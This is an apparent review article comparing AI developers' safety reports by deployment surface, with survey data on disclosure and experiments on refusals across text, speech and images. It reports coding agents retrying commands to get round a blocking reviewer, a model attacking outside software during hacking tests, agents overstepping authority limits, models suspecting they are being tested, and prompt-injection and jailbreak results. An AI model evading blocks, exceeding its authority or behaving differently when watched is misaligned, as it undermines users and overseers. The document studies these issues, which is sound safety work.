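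OpenAI also ran a separate test of long conversations, in which simulated users talked with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Each conversation developed in response to the model's replies. OpenAI scored every reply so that a lapse in the middle of a conversation would count. Astra did better than its predecessor in all three areas. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, like the prompts in the GPT-Live tests.

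The card does not mention voice. If Astra becomes the background model for GPT-Live, neither this card nor the original GPT-Live card will contain results for the two together.

#### Agents

The ChatGPT agent card had separate prompt-injection scores for several tools. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired its tests for connectors and for search and function calling because recent models had scored close to perfect. It instead reports that resistance to injected instructions on an automated internal test rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. It also reports a test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, which used 1,810 attacks in coding, tool-use and computer-use scenarios. With safeguards enabled, the estimated chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

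Much of the difference between 99.79% and 8.5% comes from what each figure counts. The internal score is an average per attempt. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would give about a 3% chance of at least one failure over fifteen independent attempts, and the remaining gap could come from harder attacks. An attacker who can send many emails cares more about the chance of getting through at least once than about the average. The 8.5% combines coding, tool use and computer use, so it doesn't give a separate rate for each.

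OpenAI tested computer use more directly in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. It made the tasks deliberately confusing, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but left a safe way to finish each one. With the default user settings, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI states in a later appendix that it designed these tests for ChatGPT Work.

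OpenAI tested whether its coding agents try to get round protections that block them. In Codex, a second model called Auto-review can block a risky command, and one test starts just after a block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the decision in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. In the other test, the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as a refused login. Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64%. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had ended and ran them without its system-level safeguards, some of which would probably have stopped these attempts.

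The wording of an agent's instructions can matter as much as its tools. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, the model attacked outside open-source software in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A report that described such a test only as "agentic" would hide this thirtyfold difference. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and UK AISI was still investigating how far this influenced its behaviour.

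#### Internal use

Employees can use a model before any customer does. OpenAI introduced strict controls on this use of Astra after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. The controls include monitoring all of Astra's tool use and requiring the model to pass alignment tests before employees can use it widely.

OpenAI also estimated how Astra would behave when its employees used it. It took 54,218 past internal Codex tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one in the production Codex scaffold. Another model simulated tool replies and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. A monitor then graded the result for severity from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that users would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received a grade of 3 or more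 on 34 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 73. Astra generally did better, but it was flagged more often for searching for login credentials.

The simulation looks fairly realistic by the company's own check. A judge model, shown the original and the simulated run, mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had done so, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal risk and advises against reading it as a direct measure of safety for customers, whose tasks differ from those of its staff. Developers rarely state so plainly that a result should not be applied to a different setting.

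### Sibling models and dots: what OpenAI retested

On 22 September 2026 OpenAI added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card. It repeated many of the card's tests on both, including those on chat, images, jailbreaks and simulated long conversations. It ran the internal Codex simulation only for GPT-6 Sol, and the appendix does not include the workplace tests for either model. OpenAI skipped its tests for the most severe level of biological capability on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the next level down.

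GPT-6 Sol and Luna use the safeguards that OpenAI built for their GPT-5.6 counterparts, which it described at the time as adapted to each model's capabilities. One type of filter detects patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI says in the Astra card that it must train and tune these filters separately for every model. The design may carry over to a new model, but its success rate has to be measured again. The appendix gives refusal scores for the two models alone, but not for the models with their filters.

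Developers sometimes apply a judgement about one model to another in much the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, which it had rated as a very low alignment risk. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall and found no new concerning alignment properties. Such a comparison can justify less testing of a weaker model, but it cannot make up for a deployment surface on which neither model was tested.

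A week after the two smaller models, OpenAI added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and follows up on tasks across ChatGPT, text messages, email and Slack. The appendix refers to the Astra results for biological and cyber capabilities. The new tests focus on what changes when an agent keeps working by itself.

One of them exposed dots to malicious email. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks, and no attack succeeded. With no successes in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3% per run. Human testers did find weaknesses, mostly in setups that needed long preparation and very permissive instructions. In response, OpenAI tightened its rules on asking for confirmation. It considered the remaining risk acceptable for launch.

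Another test gave a dot an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final task, often changing the limits of its authority along the way. Dots overstepped those limits in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated all of these violations moderate. The increase with more tasks may matter more than either rate for an agent that people are meant to leave running, but the appendix does not extend the test beyond ten intervening tasks.

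### The reports side by side

The table compares the Grok 4.20 card, the main part of the Astra card and its appendix on dots. "Result given" means that the developer reports the result of any safety or dangerous-capability test for that surface, in figures or in words. "Not mentioned" means that the report gives neither such a result nor an inherited one.

| Surface or use | Grok 4.20 | GPT-6 Astra | Dots |
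|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | Result given | Result given | Inherited |
| Image input | Result given (capability only) | Result given | Inherited |
| Voice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Coding agents | Not mentioned | Result given | Result given |
| Computer use | Not mentioned | Result given | Result given |
| Other use of tools | Result given (single-agent only) | Result given | Result given |
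| Customer fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Long conversations or chains of tasks | Not mentioned | Result given | Result given |
| Internal use | Not mentioned | Result given | Result given (Auto-review only) |

"Not mentioned" is a weaker finding in some rows than in others. The two companies may not have offered customer fine-tuning for these models, so there may have been nothing to test. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only to warn that it could bring out abilities its tests missed. The closest evidence on Grok's long conversations is the audit score for agreeing with users' persistent delusions, but xAI does not state how long those exchanges were.

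A filled cell can also suggest broader testing than was done. The inherited cells for dots are based on tests of Astra in chat, although a dot may text someone without being asked. None of the cells shows whether the developer's safeguards were running, which can change a result more than the choice of surface does.

### Safeguards on or off

Developers use "without safeguards" to mean several different things. They may test a version of the model without its refusal training, often called a helpful-only model. They may keep that training and switch off the filters and monitors around the model. Or they may leave out instructions that the product normally gives the model. The Astra card has examples of all three.

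Refusal training can hide what a model knows. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the experts' 80%. Many of its wrong answers were refusals, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. The true figure lies between the two, but the higher one is the more cautious basis for decisions about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI used helpful-only versions in several of its harder biology tests for the same reason.

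The rate of harmful answers measured with filters off is an upper limit on the rate in the product, provided that the filters only block answers and nothing else changes. If a model gives a harmful answer to a share *m* of requests, and the filters miss a share *f* of those answers, customers receive a harmful answer to *m* × *f* of requests. A test with the filters off measures only *m*, which is at least as large as *m* × *f* because *f* cannot be more than 1.

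It is a poor estimate of the actual rate, however. If *m* is 3%, the filters miss a tenth of harmful answers overall, and the model and filters fail independently, the product's rate would be 0.3%. But a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the filters, and if every such prompt did, the rate would stay at 3%. OpenAI tries to limit this overlap by training its biology refusals separately from its filters. Readers need the filters' miss rate on the requests that got past the model, which developers can measure only by testing the two together.

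Unlike filters, instructions change the model's own behavior. In the workplace tests described above, OpenAI ran each model with and without its confirmation policy, which tells an agent when to stop and ask the user. The figures are the percentage of cases with a bad outcome.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, without policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
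| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leaks | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Service disruption | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The policy more than halved the overall rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and barely changed it for Astra. The older model's rate was more than five times the new one's without the policy, but less than three times with the default settings. Comparing models without their normal instructions therefore exaggerates the improvement that customers would notice. It can also change the ranking, as with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that did worse than Sol without the policy, at 19.7%, and better with it, at 7.2%. Data leaks by Astra and service disruptions by both Astra and Sol rose slightly with the policy. Without the number of tasks, readers cannot tell whether these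 increases are due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that an added instruction improves every outcome.

OpenAI ran its deception tests without the standard instructions against deception that it includes in all its own products. The scores may therefore reflect the model's behaviour in another company's app, built on the API without similar instructions, better than its behaviour in ChatGPT.

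The product also differs between customers. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted security specialists fewer refusals. On tasks that required writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% under one form of Daybreak access. Both figures describe a service that customers can use. The higher figure is more relevant to the risk that an attacker takes over a vetted account, which OpenAI includes in its threat model.

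Safeguards can block legitimate requests, which a test without them will miss. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that also tested ChatGPT agent, tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. OpenAI also had four private companies try to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they used a special testing API that showed them which layer had blocked a request. ChatGPT users don't get this information, so the result is reassuring for the safeguards that the testing API shares with OpenAI's products.

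xAI states that it measured Grok's dangerous capabilities before applying safeguards, but it does not specify which protections were on when Grok carried out 30% of the AgentHarm tasks. When discussing that result, xAI lists real-time monitoring as a further measure to explore, which suggests that the product did not yet have it. If so, the AgentHarm score may reflect what Grok's users could obtain more closely than OpenAI's safeguards-off scores reflect what ChatGPT's users could obtain.

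OpenAI compared how often Astra's cyber requests were blocked in dots and in Codex. The rate for exploit development and attack exercises was 92% on both, and the rate for high-risk activity was 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex, which is direct evidence that the same filters work about equally well on the two surfaces. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned actions covers ChatGPT, Codex and the Responses API, but it cannot automatically pause Responses API requests that carry no record of the earlier conversation. It does not cover the Chat Completions API, where, according to OpenAI, a model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. When UK AISI tested Astra through the API, up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning were missing on long simulated hacking tasks, so a customer who relied on those summaries to monitor an agent would have seen little of what it was doing.

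## Surveys that count what developers disclose

The reports described so far come mostly from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so they can't show how many developers publish tests of a particular surface. Several research groups have tried to find out by reading many companies' public documents and counting how many contain a given piece of information. The counts depend heavily on which questions the researchers asked and how strictly they judged the answers.

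### Thirty agents and their safety information

Staufer and colleagues published their catalogue of agents in February 2026. They found 95 candidates with AI search tools and kept 30. Each agent had to be publicly available, handle general tasks and be able to make changes on a computer with limited supervision. It also had to be popular or come from a large or prominent company. They filled in 45 fields for each agent, mainly from public documents and demonstrations, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025. They did not test the agents.

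Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (isolating the agent so that its mistakes can't spread), the types of risk evaluated, internal safety results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields | Fields without information | Share |
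|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 96 | 42 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | 104 | 69 | 66% |
| All | 30 | 240 | 135 | 56% |

The sample has only five browser agents, so one fully documented product could lower their share of gaps by as much as 20 percentage points. The difference between browser and enterprise agents therefore means little, but both groups clearly have more gaps than the chat products.

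Businesses use enterprise agent platforms to build agents for their own workflows. The platforms' developers tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and certification, and often leave customers to set up guardrails. The software company HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm run a penetration test (a simulated attack) on its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

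Browser agents more obviously need testing, because they read untrusted web pages while they act. Perplexity's browser, Comet, carries out requests without stopping for approval. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of it, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. Outside security researchers found several prompt-injection weaknesses in Comet in 2025.

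The total of 135 is a rough measure because the eight fields are so different. Only eight agents had an entry for known incidents, and the blanks for the other 22 may just mean that nobody had reported a problem. The fields on testing are more informative. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders.

Developers had published internal safety results for only five agents, though they had published scores on capability benchmarks for coding or computer use for nine, and had referred to a general safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for 15. Staufer and colleagues call this a weak form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish high-level commitments but are selective about the evidence behind them.

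A blank does not mean the underlying model was untested. Almost all of the 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish long safety reports. Staufer and colleagues set out to count only evidence about the agent itself, so OpenAI's tests of GPT do not count for an enterprise agent built on it. This is the right rule for judging coverage by deployment surface, because the enterprise agent has its own tools and instructions.

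#### Two dedicated system cards or four

The rule was hard to apply consistently. In two passages, Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study, they count only two, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and do not explain the difference.

Their full entry for Claude Code suggests a reason. Claude Code is the only agent for which they found information in all eight safety fields, but four of those fields refer to the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. That card contains evidence about agents, including a section on agentic misuse and a test of attacks on tool use, but it is not a report on Claude Code. The entry also lists blocked websites and confirmations before purchases, which sound more like protections for a browser agent than for a coding program in a terminal.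 The count is two if an agent needs its own report, and may be as high as four if agent tests in a model's report are enough.

Both numbers describe the end of 2025. OpenAI published its Astra card, with the appendix on dots, after the cut-off date, and a new count would probably be higher.

#### Comparison with the previous year

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 systems available at the end of 2024. It found published safety policies for 13, internal safety evaluations for five and outside evaluations for six. The share of systems with internal evaluations rose from 7% to 17% a year later, but the number was five both times. The later catalogue left out many smaller projects, including most academic ones, and large companies publish more safety tests than others. The rise may come entirely from this change in the sample.

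Casper and colleagues also gave each system one entry, even if it could run on several models or had several releases, so an evaluation of one configuration filled the field for all of them.

### Which version is behind each surface

Abraham and Bucknall's survey, published in August 2026, asks whether an outsider can connect a published test to the system that customers use. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves but that the company has not publicly disclosed. They sort changes into three layers:

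- Model layer: changes to the weights, for instance through further training or through quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save computing power.
- System layer: changes to the parts around the weights, such as the system prompt, filters, tools, document retrieval, computing budget, and the rules that route a request to one model or another.
- Surface layer: differences between the chatbot and the API, and a switch to another model in the middle of a conversation.

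Azure applies a default content filter to GPT-5 models, and OpenAI's own API does not. A request that OpenAI's API would answer may therefore fail on Azure, even though the model is nominally the same. The filter belongs to the system layer, so the model version number does not reveal it. Its effect is visible only when someone compares the two surfaces.

A refusal score measured on OpenAI's API would be a poor guide to what Azure customers receive. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules focus on the model layer, and propose that changes to components such as filters also trigger disclosure.

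#### Method and results

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. For each company, they answered 29 questions using public documentation, terms of service and ordinary API access, and they used archived web pages to reconstruct earlier versions of the documents. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of 37. Only two questions compare a company's chatbot with its API, and they apply to the seven companies that have both. The table gives the results most relevant to deployment surfaces.

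| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Uses versioned or dated model names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results in figures | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that API customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each general model name points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated for safety | 1 of 9 (in part) |
| Lets an outsider match an API response to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
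| Discloses which snapshot serves the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Includes chatbot changes in its log for API developers | 1 of 7 |

A product name such as "GPT-5" did not count for the chatbot question. Only Mistral included chatbot changes in its developer log.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, lists scores under the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores, so API customers cannot tell from the card whether they are using the tested one.

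Anthropic is the partial exception. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, although the highest results it reports for some dangerous capabilities also draw on other internal versions.

The zero for matching responses to evaluations is more damning if the test is lenient than if it is strict. In their definitions, Abraham and Bucknall require only that an outsider be able to use public information to trace an API response to the right evaluation, and Opus 4.7 arguably comes close to passing. But when they explain the zero, they ask for a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters in use are the ones the company tested. A company could document every version carefully and still fail this stricter test, since the customer sees only the model name that the company's server returns.

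#### The same model from different hosts

Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven cloud services that host other companies' models. Customers can keep using a model on these services after its developer has stopped offering it directly. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere stopped serving one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another eleven months.

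Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses quantisation. Its customers can see the precision at which it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq's customers cannot see it for the same model. Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that a host can tie a test result to a fixed version. Customers still have to trust that Replicate is running the version the code identifies, but testers can cite an exact version.

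The survey does not count silent updates. Finding them would require querying the same service repeatedly and looking for differences, which other researchers have worked on. Even the count of DeepSeek's ten releases under one API name comes from the company's own release notes. Customers who read the notes could follow those changes, but a program that kept calling the same name would have received each new model automatically.

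### Broader indexes ask little about surfaces

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each for a piece of information a company could make public. The average score was about 40. Only a few indicators concern deployment surfaces. They cover a model's five main distribution channels, the quantisation used on each, who may use the model there and for what, and the protections against attack in the company's own products.

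Companies can earn points on these indicators by describing their surfaces without testing them. The risk evaluation indicator covers whether the company evaluated the model's risks before release and published the results at release. As worded, a report that covers only text chat would qualify, and no other definition requires a company to say which channels its tests covered. Another indicator requires the default system prompt for "at least one" channel, so a company could earn the point by publishing its chatbot's prompt and keeping its coding agent's prompt secret.

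The index also assesses only one flagship model per company. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), a page from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, lists OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3 among them. A product that runs on a different model, such as Advanced Voice Mode on GPT-4o, is not assessed. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the researchers, who compiled the other six themselves. Wan and colleagues found that the seven scored considerably higher, so the scores partly measure how willing a company was to take part.

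For *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used software to collect about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

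Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether a difference between scores comes from the deployment surface, the prompt or chance. These results are not limited to safety tests, and some details may have been lost when the software gathered them from other databases. Ghosh and colleagues classify each score by benchmark, part of the benchmark and measure, but not by deployment surface.

### What counting public documents can miss

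Both catalogues of agents invited corrections from developers to catch information missing from public documents. Developers responded for only 36% of the entries in the first catalogue and 23% in the second. Staufer and colleagues suggest that the first rate was higher because that catalogue included many academic groups, which tended to reply. Companies with commercial products, whose testing matters most here, were therefore probably the least likely to supply the missing information.

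Meta's API was available only as a preview or through a waiting list for part of Abraham and Bucknall's study, so they could not check some items directly and recorded those they could not document as unknown. This may partly explain Meta's last place. Staufer and colleagues read documents only in English and Mandarin and excluded products that companies use internally, so their catalogue would have missed a report on how a developer's own employees use agents.

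The two catalogues of agents, the scorecard and the transparency index also have no item on whether a developer tested voice, image input or customer fine-tuning for safety, so they provide no estimate of how often companies test those surfaces.

A filled field may contain very little. In the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues, entries with information average 14 words, too short to describe a test's configuration. Casper and colleagues did not turn their catalogue into a ranking, partly because they worried that companies might publish superficial statements to do well in an index. The transparency index awards scores, as do Abraham and Bucknall, so this concern applies more strongly to them.

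#### One person's scores

One person scored all the companies in Abraham and Bucknall's survey. A co-author checked whether the cited evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so we don't know how often a second scorer would have disagreed. Others can check individual scores, because the rules were fixed beforehand and the evidence is public. By contrast, Ghosh and colleagues measured agreement in their review of published recommendations on testing. Two reviewers separately classified 730 recommendations, and their agreement on several of the categories was between 0.865 and 0.895, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

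Staufer and colleagues used seven annotators, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The reviewers found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields. But if they could see the original answers, as is usual in a review, they may have accepted some they would not have chosen themselves. The conflicting counts of system cards show that some errors remained.

This weakness most affects scores that depend on interpretation. Abraham and Bucknall count six of nine companies as restricting outside benchmarking in their terms of service, but only Cohere bans it explicitly. The other five prohibit using the service to build competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. They cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, after which press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. The case supports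 their reading, but a scorer who counted only explicit bans would have recorded one company instead of six. Elsewhere, they write that four companies document changes in the behaviour of existing models, but the score beside the sentence is three.

The finding that no company discloses its chatbot's snapshot is more reliable than the ranking of companies. Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation and archived pages for counterexamples to every score of zero, and a single page naming a chatbot's snapshot would disprove the finding. In the ranking, OpenAI comes first with 23 points and Cohere second with 22, but Cohere has no comparable chatbot, so it could score at most 35 points instead of 37. As a percentage of available points, Cohere is slightly ahead, at 62.9% against 62.2%.

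## Experiments comparing text with speech and images

The surveys of developers' documents did not cover safety tests of voice or image input. Several groups of independent researchers have run such tests, giving a model the same request as text, speech and an image. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 refuse plainly harmful requests about as often in each form. Text refusal rates poorly predict speech and image results for some open models, and for risks that come from the speaker's voice or a picture rather than from the words.

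### One request in several forms

In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 200 harmful requests from two public collections. They used software to read each request aloud and to print its words on an image, so only the form changed. GPT-5.2 graded the replies. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Text | Image | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
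| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93 | 96 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 71 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97 | 97 | 95 |

Apart from GPT-4o, no model's refusal rate in speech or images was more than three points below its rate in text. Three points is six requests out of 200, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell to 71% with images, but none of its valid replies complied fully with the request. The refusal rate leaves out non-responses, such as the empty replies returned when the provider's filter blocks an answer.

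*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared text with two kinds of synthetic speech. The clean recordings had a neutral voice. The varied recordings had different accents, ages and emotions, and 30% of them had public noise or classical music in the background. The study tested eight versions of six models on explicitly harmful requests in English and Chinese (8,708 items), and DeepSeek-V3 graded the replies. In English, the open models' refusal rates in clean speech were within one percentage point of their rates in text, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of requests in speech and 82.5% in text. Moving from clean to varied recordings changed the English rates by less than one percentage point. In Chinese, it lowered the rate of Gemini 3 Flash, the most affected model, from 88.1% to 84.7%.

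These results are more reassuring than OpenAI's anecdotal evidence that background noise weakened GPT-4o's safety behaviour. But the researchers set the noise at 40% of the speaker's volume and discarded every clip in which a transcription program got more than 5% of the words wrong, so the test left out the recordings that were hardest to understand. *SARSteer* (2025) reports that natural features of speech had little effect on an older model, Qwen2-Audio. None of 50 recordings with an imitated celebrity accent led to a harmful answer, and two of 50 with laughter did. With samples this small, the true rates could be several per cent.

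Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, found much larger gaps. They converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, tested eleven models, and had five language models vote on each reply. The table shows their results for MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model, as percentages of the requests it understood.

| Form of the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 15.6 | 66.5 |
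| Speech with written instructions | 49.8 | 38.7 |
| Picture of words with written instructions | 62.3 | 28.3 |
| Picture, speech and written instructions | 61.3 | 18.0 |

MiniCPM-o may be less safe than the models in *MUSE*, but that can't fully explain the difference between the studies, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both. In *MUSE*, it refused 92% to 94% of requests in text, images and speech. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.9% for inputs in a single medium to 25.6% when text came with a picture, video or recording. *Omni-SafetyBench* put the harmful phrase in the picture or recording and referred to it in the text, so the model had to combine the two, while *MUSE* presented each request whole. The studies also used different graders, so comparing them can't show exactly how much splitting the request matters.

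Refusing harmful requests is only one kind of safe behaviour. *VoxSafeBench* also includes requests to repeat, format, check or save a secret, such as an account number or password, which the researchers expected the model not to restate. Gemini 3 Pro restated the secret in 23.9% of cases in text and 77.7% in clean speech, although it refused explicitly harmful requests at least as often in speech. The open models restated secrets slightly less often in speech than in text. Someone who reads out a card number to have it formatted may well want to hear it back, so not every restatement is harmful. Still, Gemini's rise from text to speech is too large to infer how a model handles secrets from how it handles harmful requests.

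### Risks outside the words

Another part of *VoxSafeBench* uses requests whose words are harmless and only the sound gives a reason for care. One set has 400 requests in a child's voice, such as how to use a power drill. The model was supposed to notice the child and give a warning or suggest an adult's help. GPT-4o-Audio answered every question as if an adult had asked, while Gemini 3 Pro took the child into account in 39.5% of cases. The researchers also gave the questions to three text models with a note that the speaker was a child, and the best of these took the child into account in 92.5% of cases.

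A text refusal test could not have revealed this problem, because the transcript contains nothing to refuse. However, the scoring gives no credit to a cautious answer that never mentions the child, and developers might disagree about how many of these questions need a warning. On the other hand, the models received a standing reminder that the speaker and the background might matter, so they may do worse without it.

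The voices were mostly synthetic. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers had three adults record the scripts for angry speech, a child in the background and unsafe background sounds. The average safety scores moved by at most 3.2 points. The researchers did not repeat the tests of child speakers or slurred speech with human recordings, so the evidence for those two cases is weaker.

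A request can also be risky because of its picture rather than its words. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) covers ten models that accept text and images. When the written request was itself harmful, five of the ten refused more than 90% of the time, whatever picture came with it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, refused 90.7% of the harmful requests on their own but 76.9% with a harmful picture attached. When the question was harmless and only the picture was harmful, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. A low rate here is not necessarily a fault, since people can have good reasons to ask about a violent photograph. But the results show that a model's refusal rate for harmful text is a poor guide to its refusal rate for harmful pictures.

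### Possible causes

One likely cause is that developers do much of their safety training in text. Pan and colleagues tested this by giving MiniCPM-o 2.6 more safety training. A text-only training set cut its rate of harmful answers from 15.6% to 5.7% for text prompts, from 49.8% to 26.8% for speech, and from 62.3% to 40.5% for pictures of words. A training set that combined images and text worked as well for text prompts and lowered the rates for speech and pictures of words to 16.9% and 13.6%. Text-only training therefore helped with speech and images too, but less than training that also included images. The experiment used one open model, and developers of commercial models rarely publish what their safety training contains.

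Another possible explanation is the way a model takes in sound and images. Many models have an encoder, which turns pixels or sound waves into numbers that the language model can process. A harmful request may keep its meaning through this step but fail to trigger the refusal that the model learned from text. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Harmful text reliably triggered the internal activity linked to refusal, while risky combinations of image and text often did not. The researchers extracted the pattern of activity from refused text and added it to the models' activity on image cases they had failed to refuse. This made refusal more likely, showing that the models could refuse these cases but that the images had not triggered it. The change had less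 effect on harmless questions about images.

Readable words in an image seem to help trigger refusals. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* gave ten models harmful images with a neutral question. The models refused 10% to 93% of natural images and 61% to 100% of images that contained the harmful text. This may be why *MUSE*, whose images contained only words, found almost no gap between text and images.

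Filters are a third candidate. The filter on GPT-4o's voice mode checked transcripts, which are identical when a child and an adult ask the same question about a drill. A filter of this kind can work well when the harm is in the words. *AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark of audio models, includes spoken jailbreaks. GPT-4o refused 97.8% to 98.9% of them when a separate program transcribed the speech first, and two versions of GPT-4o Audio, which takes in the sound directly, refused 97.8% and 99.4%. Transcription made almost no difference to refusal rates in this test, but it would have removed the sound of a child's voice. Filters that work on sound are still uncommon. *OmniGuard* (2025), which presents one, calls the area largely unexplored.

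Voice can affect the reply as well as the request. A good answer to someone in distress may acknowledge their feelings, name the danger, make clear who is at fault and say what to do. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) suggests that a voice model may have to drop some of these because listeners can't skim a long answer. If so, a voice reply might pass a test for harmful content alone and still leave out important advice.

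### When the model misunderstands

A model that mishears a harmful request usually won't give a harmful answer, so it may look safe. If a model understands a share *u* of requests and gives harmful answers to a share *h* of those, testers will measure a harmful-answer rate of *u* × *h*. For example, if *h* is 20% in both text and speech, but the model understands every written request and only 60% of spoken ones, the measured rates are 20% for text and 12% for speech. The voice mode looks safer, even though the model is just as likely to give a harmful answer to a request it understands.

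The researchers handled this problem in several ways, but none solved it completely. The transcription check in *VoxSafeBench* removed unclear recordings, but another model may still mishear a clip that one program can transcribe. The check also discarded 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for varieties of Chinese. The groups with the highest discard rates may be the ones models are most likely to mishear.

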